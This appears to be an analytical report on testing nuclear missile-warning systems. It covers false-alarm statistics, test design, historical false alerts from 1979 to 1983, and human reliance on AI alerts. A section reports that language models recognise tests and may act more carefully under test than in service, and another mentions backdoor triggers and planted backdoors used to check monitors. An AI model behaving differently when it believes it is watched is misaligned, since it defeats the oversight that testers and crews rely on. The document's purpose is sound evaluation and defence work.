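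In general, if a is the chance of an attack in a given hour, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then

P(attack, given an alert) = a d / [a d + (1 − a) f]

People tend to overlook the base rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the consequences for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even software that catches every intrusion must wrongly flag no more than about one harmless record in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed intrusions, limit how useful such software can be, and expected staff to start ignoring alarms if most were false.

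For the warning system above, raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would likewise hardly change the probability that an alert is real. Cutting false alarms to one per million hours would make about half of all alerts real, but demonstrating that rate on live data would take 3 million hours, or 342 years, without a false alarm.

### How a crisis changes the answer

In a crisis an attack becomes more likely, so the same alert from the same system means something different.

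| Chance of an attack in a given hour | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% |

Testers can measure the detection and false-alarm rates, but the starting probabilities in the left-hand column have to come from intelligence and judgement. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* points out that these figures may be fuzzy because there is so little evidence for them. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) recommends that analysts revise their estimate after each signal, which suits a fast-moving crisis but still requires a starting figure. Sensor tests cannot settle whether that figure should be one in 100,000 or one in 1,000, and advisers who disagree about it will also disagree about whether an alert is probably false or probably real.

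An opponent who wants a false alert to be believed should therefore wait for a crisis. Suppose that in a given hour the chance of an attack is one in 1,000, and the crew relies on the tested false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. The crew will think an alert is 91 per cent likely to be real. If there is also a 1 per cent chance that someone is spoofing an alert, it is only 9 per cent likely to be real. The spoofer could be a third party that wants to start a war between two other countries.

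Cold War procedures made this worse. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's (2013) study of accidental nuclear war describes the rules at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, based on the work of the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair. By Blair's account, NORAD gave infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence equal weight, and positive signs from any two justified a high-confidence warning, so intelligence of a crisis could replace a second sensor. NORAD also came to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a sign of attack, so an opponent could have produced one of the signs by cutting a feed. Whether current procedures keep any of these rules is not public. Testers with access to the crisis rules should apply them in at least some runs.

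In the main study, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), the same researchers modelled calm periods and crises separately. Their average estimate was a 2 per cent chance per year that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a mistaken warning. About half of that risk came from crises, although on the model's assumptions crises took up only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

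The estimate's 90 per cent range runs from 0.02 to 7 per cent a year, a factor of 350. Barrett and colleagues had no past cases from which to estimate the chance that leaders would launch after a serious false warning in a crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to single figures. Wallace, Crissey and Sennott had earlier estimated, in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), that if both sides were ready to launch on warning, a false alarm bad enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Both studies relied on NORAD's false-alarm data from the period. Barrett and colleagues also modelled nuclear terrorism, but not spoofed sensor data.

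### When runs repeat one another

The 3/n limit assumes that the runs are independent. In the worked plan, the 200 attack runs in each condition come from 20 scenarios with ten random seeds each. If the scenario alone decides whether the system fails, all ten seeds produce the same result and the team has only 20 independent results. Zero failures would then support a limit of about 14 per cent instead of 1.5 per cent.

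Most cases lie in between. If each scenario has m runs, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario, the effective number of runs is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.2, the 200 runs are equivalent to about 71 independent runs, and the limit is about 4 per cent. Running 200 different scenarios once each would give a better limit for the same computing time, but would require more work to write the scenarios.

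Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied a related problem, in which one run affects the next. Software failures often cluster, because conditions drift into a region that the software handles badly and stay there, or because one failure corrupts the software's memory. They found that when test results can be correlated in this way, tests without failures can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence if it was too low to begin with.

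An invented example shows how a perfect test record can be evidence for the worse of two systems. The good system fails independently in 0.1 per cent of runs, while the bad one fails in 10 per cent, but in blocks so long that 10,000 consecutive runs will almost always fall entirely inside or outside a block. The good system has about one chance in 22,000 of completing 10,000 runs without a failure, and the bad system has a chance of nearly 90 per cent. A perfect record is therefore evidence for the bad system. A few isolated failures would be more reassuring, because they would make long blocks unlikely.

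Years of quiet peacetime operation could be one such block. They would look the same whether or not the system fails as soon as a crisis begins.

### What the runs leave out

More simulated runs reduce random error but don't correct flaws in the simulator. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator omits a feature of real radar data that would make the system fail. After 30,000 runs without a failure, the 3/n limit is 0.01 per cent, but the chance of failure on the first real attack is still about 5 per cent. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) warns that controlled tests may miss much of the complexity of real operations, and recommends combining evidence from models and tests with different levels of realism.

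A failure rate also depends on the mixture of attacks in the test. Suppose a system fails in 0.1 per cent of runs against each of nine kinds of attack, and in 60 per cent of runs against a tenth. A test with equal numbers of each kind would give an overall failure rate of 6.1 per cent. A team that didn't think of the tenth attack would report 0.1 per cent, even though an opponent who used it would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore report a separate rate for each attack, as well as the worst case discussed earlier.

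Test results also go out of date. Retraining can change how a neural network handles cases it used to get right, and even a sensor software update can alter the data the network receives, according to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023). If developers retrain the model every month, testers can repeat the worked plan each time in simulation, but not on a single hardware rig, where the plan takes half a year.

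Opponents also learn a system's weaknesses over time. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, propose comparing how fast an opponent can find a weakness with how fast developers can repair it. If finding one takes three months and repairing it takes five, and the opponent starts looking for the next only after each repair, the opponent knows of an unrepaired weakness for five months out of every eight.

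Random testing can also miss rare combinations of conditions. Twenty conditions that can each be on or off, such as a solar storm, a missing satellite or a clock error, have more than a million combinations. If one dangerous combination has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring in each run, 30,000 random runs have only a 26 per cent chance of including it. Backdoor triggers are even harder to find by chance, and the National Academies committee called testing for every possible one intractable.

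### Models that recognise a test

Frontier language models now often recognise that they are being tested. A model that summarises intelligence for a warning crew may be more careful during tests than in service. If so, a clean test record might be only weak evidence of how it handles real reports.

Suppose a model makes no serious error in 3,000 test cases, which would normally support an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on its serious error rate. If it recognised 2,700 of the cases as tests, only the other 300 are good evidence about live use, and the limit rises to 1 per cent. Even that may be too low, because the model may have recognised some of those 300 as tests without mentioning it.

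Testers can train a separate classifier to tell test cases from archived live ones, to find clues a model might use to recognise a test. If the classifier succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the test cases are too easy to recognise, and its decisions may show why. For example, every test report might have an unusually tidy format, or every test attack might begin on the hour. Testers can also insert test cases into a copy of the ordinary message flow, so that most of the traffic is real.

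A fusion network can have a similar problem without being aware that it is being tested. If simulated radar noise is smoother than real noise, the network may be more accurate on simulated data because the data are easier.

### Sampling rare failures

Ordinary random testing spends nearly all its runs on cases where nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling makes dangerous cases more common in the test and then corrects for this in the arithmetic. If a case x has probability P(x) in normal use and Q(x) in the test, the estimated failure rate over N runs is

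(1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Testing risky situations more often can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the vehicles around a simulated self-driving car to make risky moves at selected moments and drive normally the rest of the time. This raised the car's crash rate from about one in 6 million short drives to one in 300. After they weighted the results to correct for the added risk, their estimate agreed with ordinary testing but took an average of 91,000 tests instead of 190 million.

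Feng and colleagues could do this because they had large records of how people really drive, which supplied P. A tester of a warning system may have similar records for weather, clutter and equipment faults, but none exist for a future opponent's choices.

Suppose an infrared feed fails by accident in one run in 1,000. Testers deliberately cut the feed in 5,000 of 10,000 runs. The system misses the missile in 50 of those 5,000 runs and in none of the others. The system's miss rate during an outage is 1 per cent, so accidental outages cause a miss in about one run in 100,000. If testers had relied on accidental outages, 10,000 runs would have included only about ten, and probably no misses. But if an opponent can cut the feed at will, the relevant miss rate is 1 per cent.

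The result also needs a margin of error. The 5,000 clean runs without an outage are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06 per cent from other causes, which is 60 times the estimate for accidental outages. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes a method for stating both how accurate such an estimate is and how confident testers can be in that accuracy after a limited number of samples.

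### Safety arguments

A safety argument, or safety case, breaks a large claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence and assumptions. For example, the claim that false data in one radar feed cannot produce a confirmed warning could depend on three smaller claims: that infrared detection uses no radar data, that the software requires both radar and infrared detections to confirm a warning, and that no operator can override this requirement alone. Engineers can check the software requirement by inspecting the code, which covers cases that no test run included.

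Evidence from outside the test also reduces the number of runs needed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists examples such as successful use elsewhere, detailed analysis of the code and the quality of the development process. The paper extends an approach in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

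If an assessor wants to be 95 per cent confident that a system fails in no more than 1 per cent of runs, the number of failure-free runs needed depends on how much confidence the evidence justifies, before testing, that the rate is 0.1 per cent or lower. If that confidence is 10 per cent, the most pessimistic calculation requires 569 runs. At 50 per cent it requires 326, and at 90 per cent it requires 83. Strong evidence can therefore replace several hundred runs, but an assessor who is overconfident in it would stop testing too early. The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can change such results significantly.

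### Live data and monitoring

Testers can apply the 3/n rule to comparisons between a simulator and real events. If the simulator closely reproduces all of 30 live events, it probably disagrees with reality in fewer than 10 per cent of similar cases. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 300 matching events, far more than any programme of missile flight tests can provide. For infrared satellites, routine launches by other countries are a more plentiful source, since operators at the Colorado control station see several in a quiet shift. Testers can use these launches to validate the simulation of an ordinary launch, but not of a large attack with decoys and jamming.

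Monitoring after fielding has a similar limit. From 1977 to 1983, NORAD held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year to check possible signs of attack, according to Barrett and colleagues. If a system produces 100 false alarms a year, its owners can estimate the annual rate to within about 20 per cent, but they get no data on how often it would miss a nuclear attack, because none occurs during the monitoring.

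Porter and colleagues recommend building data recording into the system so that testers can learn from exercises and operations. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly, they suggest fielding the least risky function first, under supervision, while the software records what its riskier functions would have done. A fusion model could run this way beside the existing warning system for a year without sending alerts. The National Academies committee also recommends monitors that watch for a drop in performance during use. Testers can check these monitors with planted backdoors.

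### Finding faults or breeding false assurance

Some researchers value adversarial tests mainly for finding faults and comparing systems. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to search for the most likely ways that ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system for aircraft, could let two planes come dangerously close. They also searched for cases in which it failed but the older system did not. The developers received the results while they could still change the design. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such searches generally cannot prove that no failures exist. *How Do We Fail?* (2022) applied a similar search to driving software and found small disturbances that broke its tracking. In one case, simulated bad weather made a car driving straight ahead seem about to turn across the test vehicle's path.

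Comparing two systems takes far fewer runs than estimating the absolute failure rate of either. Suppose both face the same 400 independent scenarios. The old system fails in 16 that the new one handles, and the new one fails in 4 that the old one handles. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1 per cent of the time. Many of the simulator's errors also affect both systems alike, so they distort the comparison less, but the ranking may still reverse under an attack that the test left out.

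Porter and colleagues argue that testers cannot wait for perfect methods because the military is already fielding AI systems. They also say critics should offer solutions as well as objections.

But they also warn that traditional methods may misinform decision-makers about the risks of these systems. Without knowing how a black-box model reaches its decisions, testers cannot infer how it will behave in cases they haven't tried. Salako and Zhao add that assuming independence without justification can make a reliability claim too optimistic. Axelsson similarly questioned the low false-alarm rates in a study of intrusion detectors, because the developers had seen training data very similar to the test data.

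The two views conflict only when someone treats a test result as the failure rate to expect in war. Official language makes that easy. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "sufficient confidence that the probability and consequences of failures have been minimized", without setting a number or defining "sufficient". A commander who reads "below 1 per cent" may take it as a forecast. That is less likely if the report states that the system missed no attacks in 300 runs on one simulator, that the runs covered only five known attacks, and that the system has since been retrained.

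## What past false warnings show about tests and operators

False warnings show how crews behave when they do not know the warning is false. Planned tests rarely show this. Declassified documents describe three American cases from 1979 and 1980 in detail, and there are shorter accounts of a Soviet case from 1983. Tests caused two of the American cases and may have caused part of the third.

### November 1979: a test scenario on live screens

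On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, reported to President Carter that a test attack scenario had entered the live display. William Odom, a White House aide, forwarded Brown's report with *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

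Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute because they also received data directly from sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. By Brown's account, a conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from when the test data first appeared.

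Sources disagree about how the military reacted. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert, and Kimball (2019) describes a full alert. Brown's account probably deserves more weight because he reported within two weeks of the alarm and could question the commanders, although he had reason to reassure the president.

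Wright also repeats the common story that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software testing NORAD's new computers had somehow fed a simulated attack into the regular display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after a four-month investigation that testers could not reproduce the failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

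To catch this fault, testers needed to check the connection between the test software and live screens by sending a harmless marked message from the software and looking for it on the screens. A test of how well the software displayed an attack would have missed the fault, since the display was convincing. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the false alarm it got a separate test facility, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

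### March 1980: two more tests go wrong

Four months later, tests caused two false events in two days. On 5 March, staff were checking a new west coast radar site before it entered service, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). Two simulated runs went well. In the third, the radar's computer classified one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. A minute later, NORAD called a missile display conference, the lowest level of conference, in which duty officers at the command centres compare what they see. The officers quickly recognised the mistake.

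Testers who had stopped after two good runs would have missed the fault. Replaying only simulated targets might also miss it, because the fault occurred when the computer confused simulated data with real data. A better test would mix labelled simulated targets with live radar detections, disconnect the line to NORAD, and check that every simulated target kept its label.

The next day's test linked a satellite ground station with NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. The organisers had given 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights and opened a telephone line to all users. Even so, a switch in the wrong position at a station in Australia sent test data out as real, and NORAD called another conference. The Joint Chiefs blamed the operator in Australia. The Pentagon's research chief, William Perry, wrote the same day that an operator in Colorado had given Australia the wrong order.

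A software test would have missed this, because the software responded correctly to the switch setting. Testers could have found the weakness by disconnecting the outgoing line and deliberately setting the switch wrongly. The precautions did work in one respect, since the test team recognised the error at once and no forces reacted.

### June 1980: one chip and 33 minutes

In 2023, the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig reconstructed the best-documented case on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command centres to check that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. According to the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a faulty chip in the device that assembled the messages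 randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a reserve command centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody called a conference. The fault returned in the early hours of 3 June. The table follows Podvig's timeline, with minutes counted from the first false display at SAC.

| Minute | What happened on 3 June |
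|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 3 | NORAD gives an "all clear" because no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | SAC's display has cleared, and crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
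| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 15 | NORAD judges the information false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally states that there is no attack |
| 32 | The threat conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

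During the first conference, a display also showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed. The satellites and radars never showed an attack. NORAD's own screens didn't show the false numbers either, because their data arrived by another route, as Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

Engineers then installed a program to catch the error if it recurred. They also returned the computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. On the afternoon of 6 June, SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the Maryland centre's showed 2,020. The new program did not stop the false messages, and two minutes after the first one appeared, SAC again sent crews to start their engines.

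NORAD formally rejected the second warning after three and a half minutes, and the conference ended half a minute later. SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes. False numbers kept appearing for most of that time, but everyone involved had reason to distrust them. Hart and Goldwater write that the attempt to reproduce the fault succeeded, while Podvig allows that the timing may have been a coincidence.

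### Where the accounts of June disagree

Hart and Goldwater report that SAC called NORAD at the start of the 3 June alert and learned that NORAD had no sign of a launch. No other account mentions the call. If it happened, NORAD rejected the warning four times before the conference ended.

They also explain the threat assessment conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous", since NORAD had already judged the data false. The higher-level conference also prompted the Pacific Command to launch its aircraft.

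GAO lists another threat assessment conference on 6 June, which Podvig thinks is a mistake. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, supports Podvig because it describes the response as contained below the level of such a conference. It also says that the president's airborne command post "did not move". Podvig applies this remark to 3 June and tries to reconcile it with the aircraft having taxied into position for take-off that day. The two accounts don't conflict, because the memo describes 6 June.

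Sources also disagree about the date of a famous telephone call. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later recalled that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November 1979, whereas Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely because that alert began at about 2.25 a.m. in Washington, the missile counts resemble the 200 and 2,020 on SAC's display, and Odom wrote that he had monitored the conference call, according to a separate page from the National Security Archive.

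### What would have caught the faulty chip

A test of NORAD's attack analysis would have missed the fault because the analysis was correct throughout. A test that checked only NORAD's screens would also have missed it. In August 1980, Brown named three causes in the Department of Defense's *False Alerts*: the faulty chip, weak error checks, and the NORAD crew's inability to see what their computers were sending to others. He thought correcting any one of them beforehand would have prevented the alerts or ended them sooner.

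The error checks were weak partly because the system removed and restored them as a message passed from one component to the next, so errors introduced in between could go undetected. Testers could have found this by changing digits in a recorded message at each stage of its path and watching the screens at the receiving end.

Testing the chip would not have been enough. By July, NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again, and its computers contained 552 circuit boards of similar design. As Podvig points out, random 2s also don't explain the displays of 6 and 9,000 missiles, so the diagnosis may have been incomplete.

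The failed repair also shows that engineers needed to test the new program on the recorded false messages of 3 June and on thousands of random variations of them for each command centre.

Past records would have been little help in predicting the fault that sent the bomber crews to their aircraft, because they left out failures of that kind. From January 1979 to June 1980, NORAD held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, all because sensors had detected something or staff had changed the sensors' settings. Computers and communications equipment also produced false information, perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of it until June 1980.

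### September 1983: five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported a small salvo of American missiles. Chatham House says that the system reported five missiles and that unusual sunlight passing through clouds caused the false alarm. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, doubted that the United States would attack with so few missiles, and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. He later said that he had defied protocol by not passing the alert to Moscow, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

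The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits Petrov with stopping a retaliatory launch. The other accounts support only the smaller claim that he withheld a report. Other people would still have had to believe it and order a launch, and how they would have reacted is unknown. The same report might have seemed more credible two months later, when a Soviet war scare developed.

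Tests with real rocket launches would have shown that the satellites could detect missiles, but not that sunlight could trigger a false alarm. A simulator would have revealed the fault only if its designers had included the right combination of sun, cloud and viewing angle. The best chance of finding it was to run the satellites through all four seasons before connecting them to the alert system. Designers had also failed to anticipate a natural signal in 1960, when an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack.

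An opponent could also exploit Petrov's reasoning, because a crew that dismisses every warning of a small attack as a malfunction would dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles. A fair test of operators therefore includes simulated small attacks as well as false warnings of them.

### Tests as a source of false warnings

Tests directly caused the false warnings in November 1979 and on both days in March 1980. If the attempt to reproduce the June fault succeeded, testing caused a fourth false warning. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) attributed the system's false warnings to a malfunctioning chip and lax test procedures.

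The separate facility built after November addressed only part of this problem. It reproduced NORAD's computers, so engineers could test new software there. But a check of a new radar and a test of the links between command centres caused the two events in March, and the facility could not replace either one. Those tests need real equipment, so they also need a barrier between the test data and the live system.

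The June fault called for a similar precaution. NORAD had a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, but made it the main system only after the second alert. If engineers had moved live warning to the backup first, they could have run the suspect machine with its outgoing lines disconnected and recorded the errors safely.

### When procedure outweighed judgement

SAC's first reaction on 3 June followed a sensible rule. By 1980 nuclear-armed bombers waited on the ground, though some had stayed in the air earlier in the Cold War. Submarine-launched missiles could arrive within minutes and destroy the bombers there. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the bombers' alert level therefore had to rise on any warning, however unlikely. Starting the engines was reversible, and crews often practised it.

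The rule is harder to defend for SAC's alarm on 6 June. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated the day before, the command centres had kept a special telephone line open since the first alert so that staff could overrule a false display immediately.

Podvig argues that officers followed their checklists too readily. They could see that the sensors showed nothing, yet they still gave great weight to a display of random numbers. The checklists had no option for distrusting the display, and the officers did not feel free to invent one.

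After 6 June, the Pentagon changed its procedure to require the check that good judgement would have suggested. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), SAC would no longer raise its alert until either NORAD had expressed enough confidence in a warning or sensor data had arrived directly. Petrov was reprimanded for breaking a written rule, but a rule like this one can protect an officer who decides to wait.

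Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began while stray data was in the system. The June alert lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than a land-based missile takes to reach its target. Testers could study this by putting random counts on one display, starting a simulated attack ten minutes later, and measuring how much longer the crew takes to recognise it than a crew that saw no false counts.

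### Why a drill changes behaviour

In November 1979, NORAD's staff did not know about the simulated attack and could not immediately tell that it was false. On 6 March 1980, staff knew that a test was under way and recognised stray test data at once. The two events differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the same crew could perform very differently depending on what it has been told.

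A crew in a drill expects something to happen, so it may notice a faint signal that it would miss on an ordinary night. It also knows that nobody will die if it makes a mistake, so it may report an attack more readily. A drill can therefore overstate both how alert a crew normally is and how willing it would be to raise a real alarm.

Safety rules make it hard to avoid these effects. Hayes records that operators in the American theatre warning system begin voice reports in an exercise with "exercise, exercise, exercise". The words stop a drill from starting a real alert, but they also remove the doubt that testers want to study. Testers can leave them out only in an isolated simulator, where no message can reach anyone outside. They can run long, quiet shifts there and ask crew members afterwards when they first suspected a test.

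Drills are better at measuring actions that don't depend on whether people believe an attack is real. A bomber crew that hears the alarm runs to its aircraft and starts the engines in both a drill and a real alert, so a drill gives a good estimate of how long that takes. Drills are worse at predicting whether the duty controller would sound the alarm, because that decision depends on whether the controller believes the warning.

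### Release rules in a crisis

Requiring one release action instead of two in a crisis, as described earlier for theatre warning, removes a fairly narrow safeguard. Hayes notes that the two-action rule differs from the rule that two people must act together. One operator takes both actions, so the second guards against a slip of the hand but not a mistaken belief.

Suppose an operator accidentally presses the release button in one of every 1,000 events, and accidentally presses it again in one of every 100 of those cases. Under the two-action rule, a crew handling 20 events a day would make one accidental release in about 14 years. In a war, with 300 events a day and only one action required, the crew would make one about every three days. These figures are invented, but they show how the effects of a heavier workload and a looser rule can multiply.

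The faster rule may still be right for a unit under fire, and operators can cancel a false report. But the cancellation has to arrive before anyone acts on the report, so testers need to measure how long it takes to arrive when crews work at wartime speed and under the wartime rule.

Another rule requires staff to prevent further false releases when a fault keeps producing false reports, and allows them to disconnect their own reporting system until they have corrected the problem. An opponent who can insert enough false reports might therefore stop a site from reporting without attacking it. A red team should try this, and testers should record how many false reports staff tolerate before they disconnect and whether another site takes over.

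### Testing reliance on an AI alert

The officers had three reasons to reject the June 1980 warning: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command centres saw different attacks. A modern fusion system could remove the last two by turning corrupted data into a plausible picture of an attack and sending that picture to every command centre. The June 1980 repair was a step in this direction, because the backup computer gave all the centres the same information.

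Podvig asks what would happen if an AI model had produced the display. An officer could still call NORAD, but the call might not help if NORAD did not know how the model had reached its conclusion. Experience with conventional weapons gives some reason for concern. Chatham House notes that the American Patriot air defence system shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 although people were in the loop. It also cites reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies targets, had too little time to check its recommendations.

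These cases show that human checks can fail, but they don't measure how often people follow wrong advice that they would otherwise have rejected. Testers can measure this by adapting the earlier two-group test of infrared alarms so that one group also sees an AI alert that is sometimes wrong.

Suppose each crew judges 20 cases, and the AI is right in 16 and wrong in 4. The invented results are as follows.

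| Cases | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (16) | 80% | 95% |
| AI is wrong (4) | 80% | 50% |
| All 20 | 80% | 86% |

The AI raises the crews' overall accuracy by 6 points, but when it is wrong, their error rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent. At these rates, the AI helps only if it is wrong in fewer than a third of cases. If an opponent can make it wrong in half of cases, crews with the AI are right 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent without it.

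Testers should assess false alerts and missed attacks separately, because a crew may check the sensors after an alert but not when the AI gives no alert. They should also vary how long crews have to decide. If crews reject most false alerts when they have ten minutes but accept them when they have two, the human check depends on time that a missile attack may not leave. The order of the cases also matters, because a crew that has seen 50 correct alerts may treat the next one differently from a crew that has just seen a mistake.

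### How much a human check guarantees

Brown told Carter that automatic systems would sometimes produce misleading warnings, but that people would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, before anyone did anything irreversible. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. Outside experts who reviewed NORAD's computers concluded that the June events "by themselves" could not have led to an improper use of nuclear weapons.

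Podvig concludes nearly the opposite, that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, also warns that the outcome could have been worse if a false alert had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since a Soviet training launch of four real missiles on 15 March 1980 had led to a threat assessment conference when one appeared to be heading towards the United States.

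The record cannot settle the dispute statistically. People stopped the four alerts of 9 November 1979, 3 and 6 June 1980, and 26 September 1983 before anyone launched a weapon. Even if the four were independent and typical, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 53 per cent, by the method used earlier for test runs without a failure. NORAD also held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America from January 1979 to June 1980, and counting them would lower that limit to about 2 per cent. But most of those were probably easy to resolve, so they are weak evidence of how people would respond to a convincing false attack in a crisis.

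The American cases support Brown on one point and Podvig on another. People did prevent irreversible steps, but in June they repeatedly took precautions against an attack that their sensors did not show. They could check the warnings against reliable data because the false data had not reached the sensors or the direct lines from them. A crew that sees only a fused picture could not make that check. Testers can find out how much this matters by repeating the June alert in a simulator with two groups of crews, one with direct sensor displays and one without.
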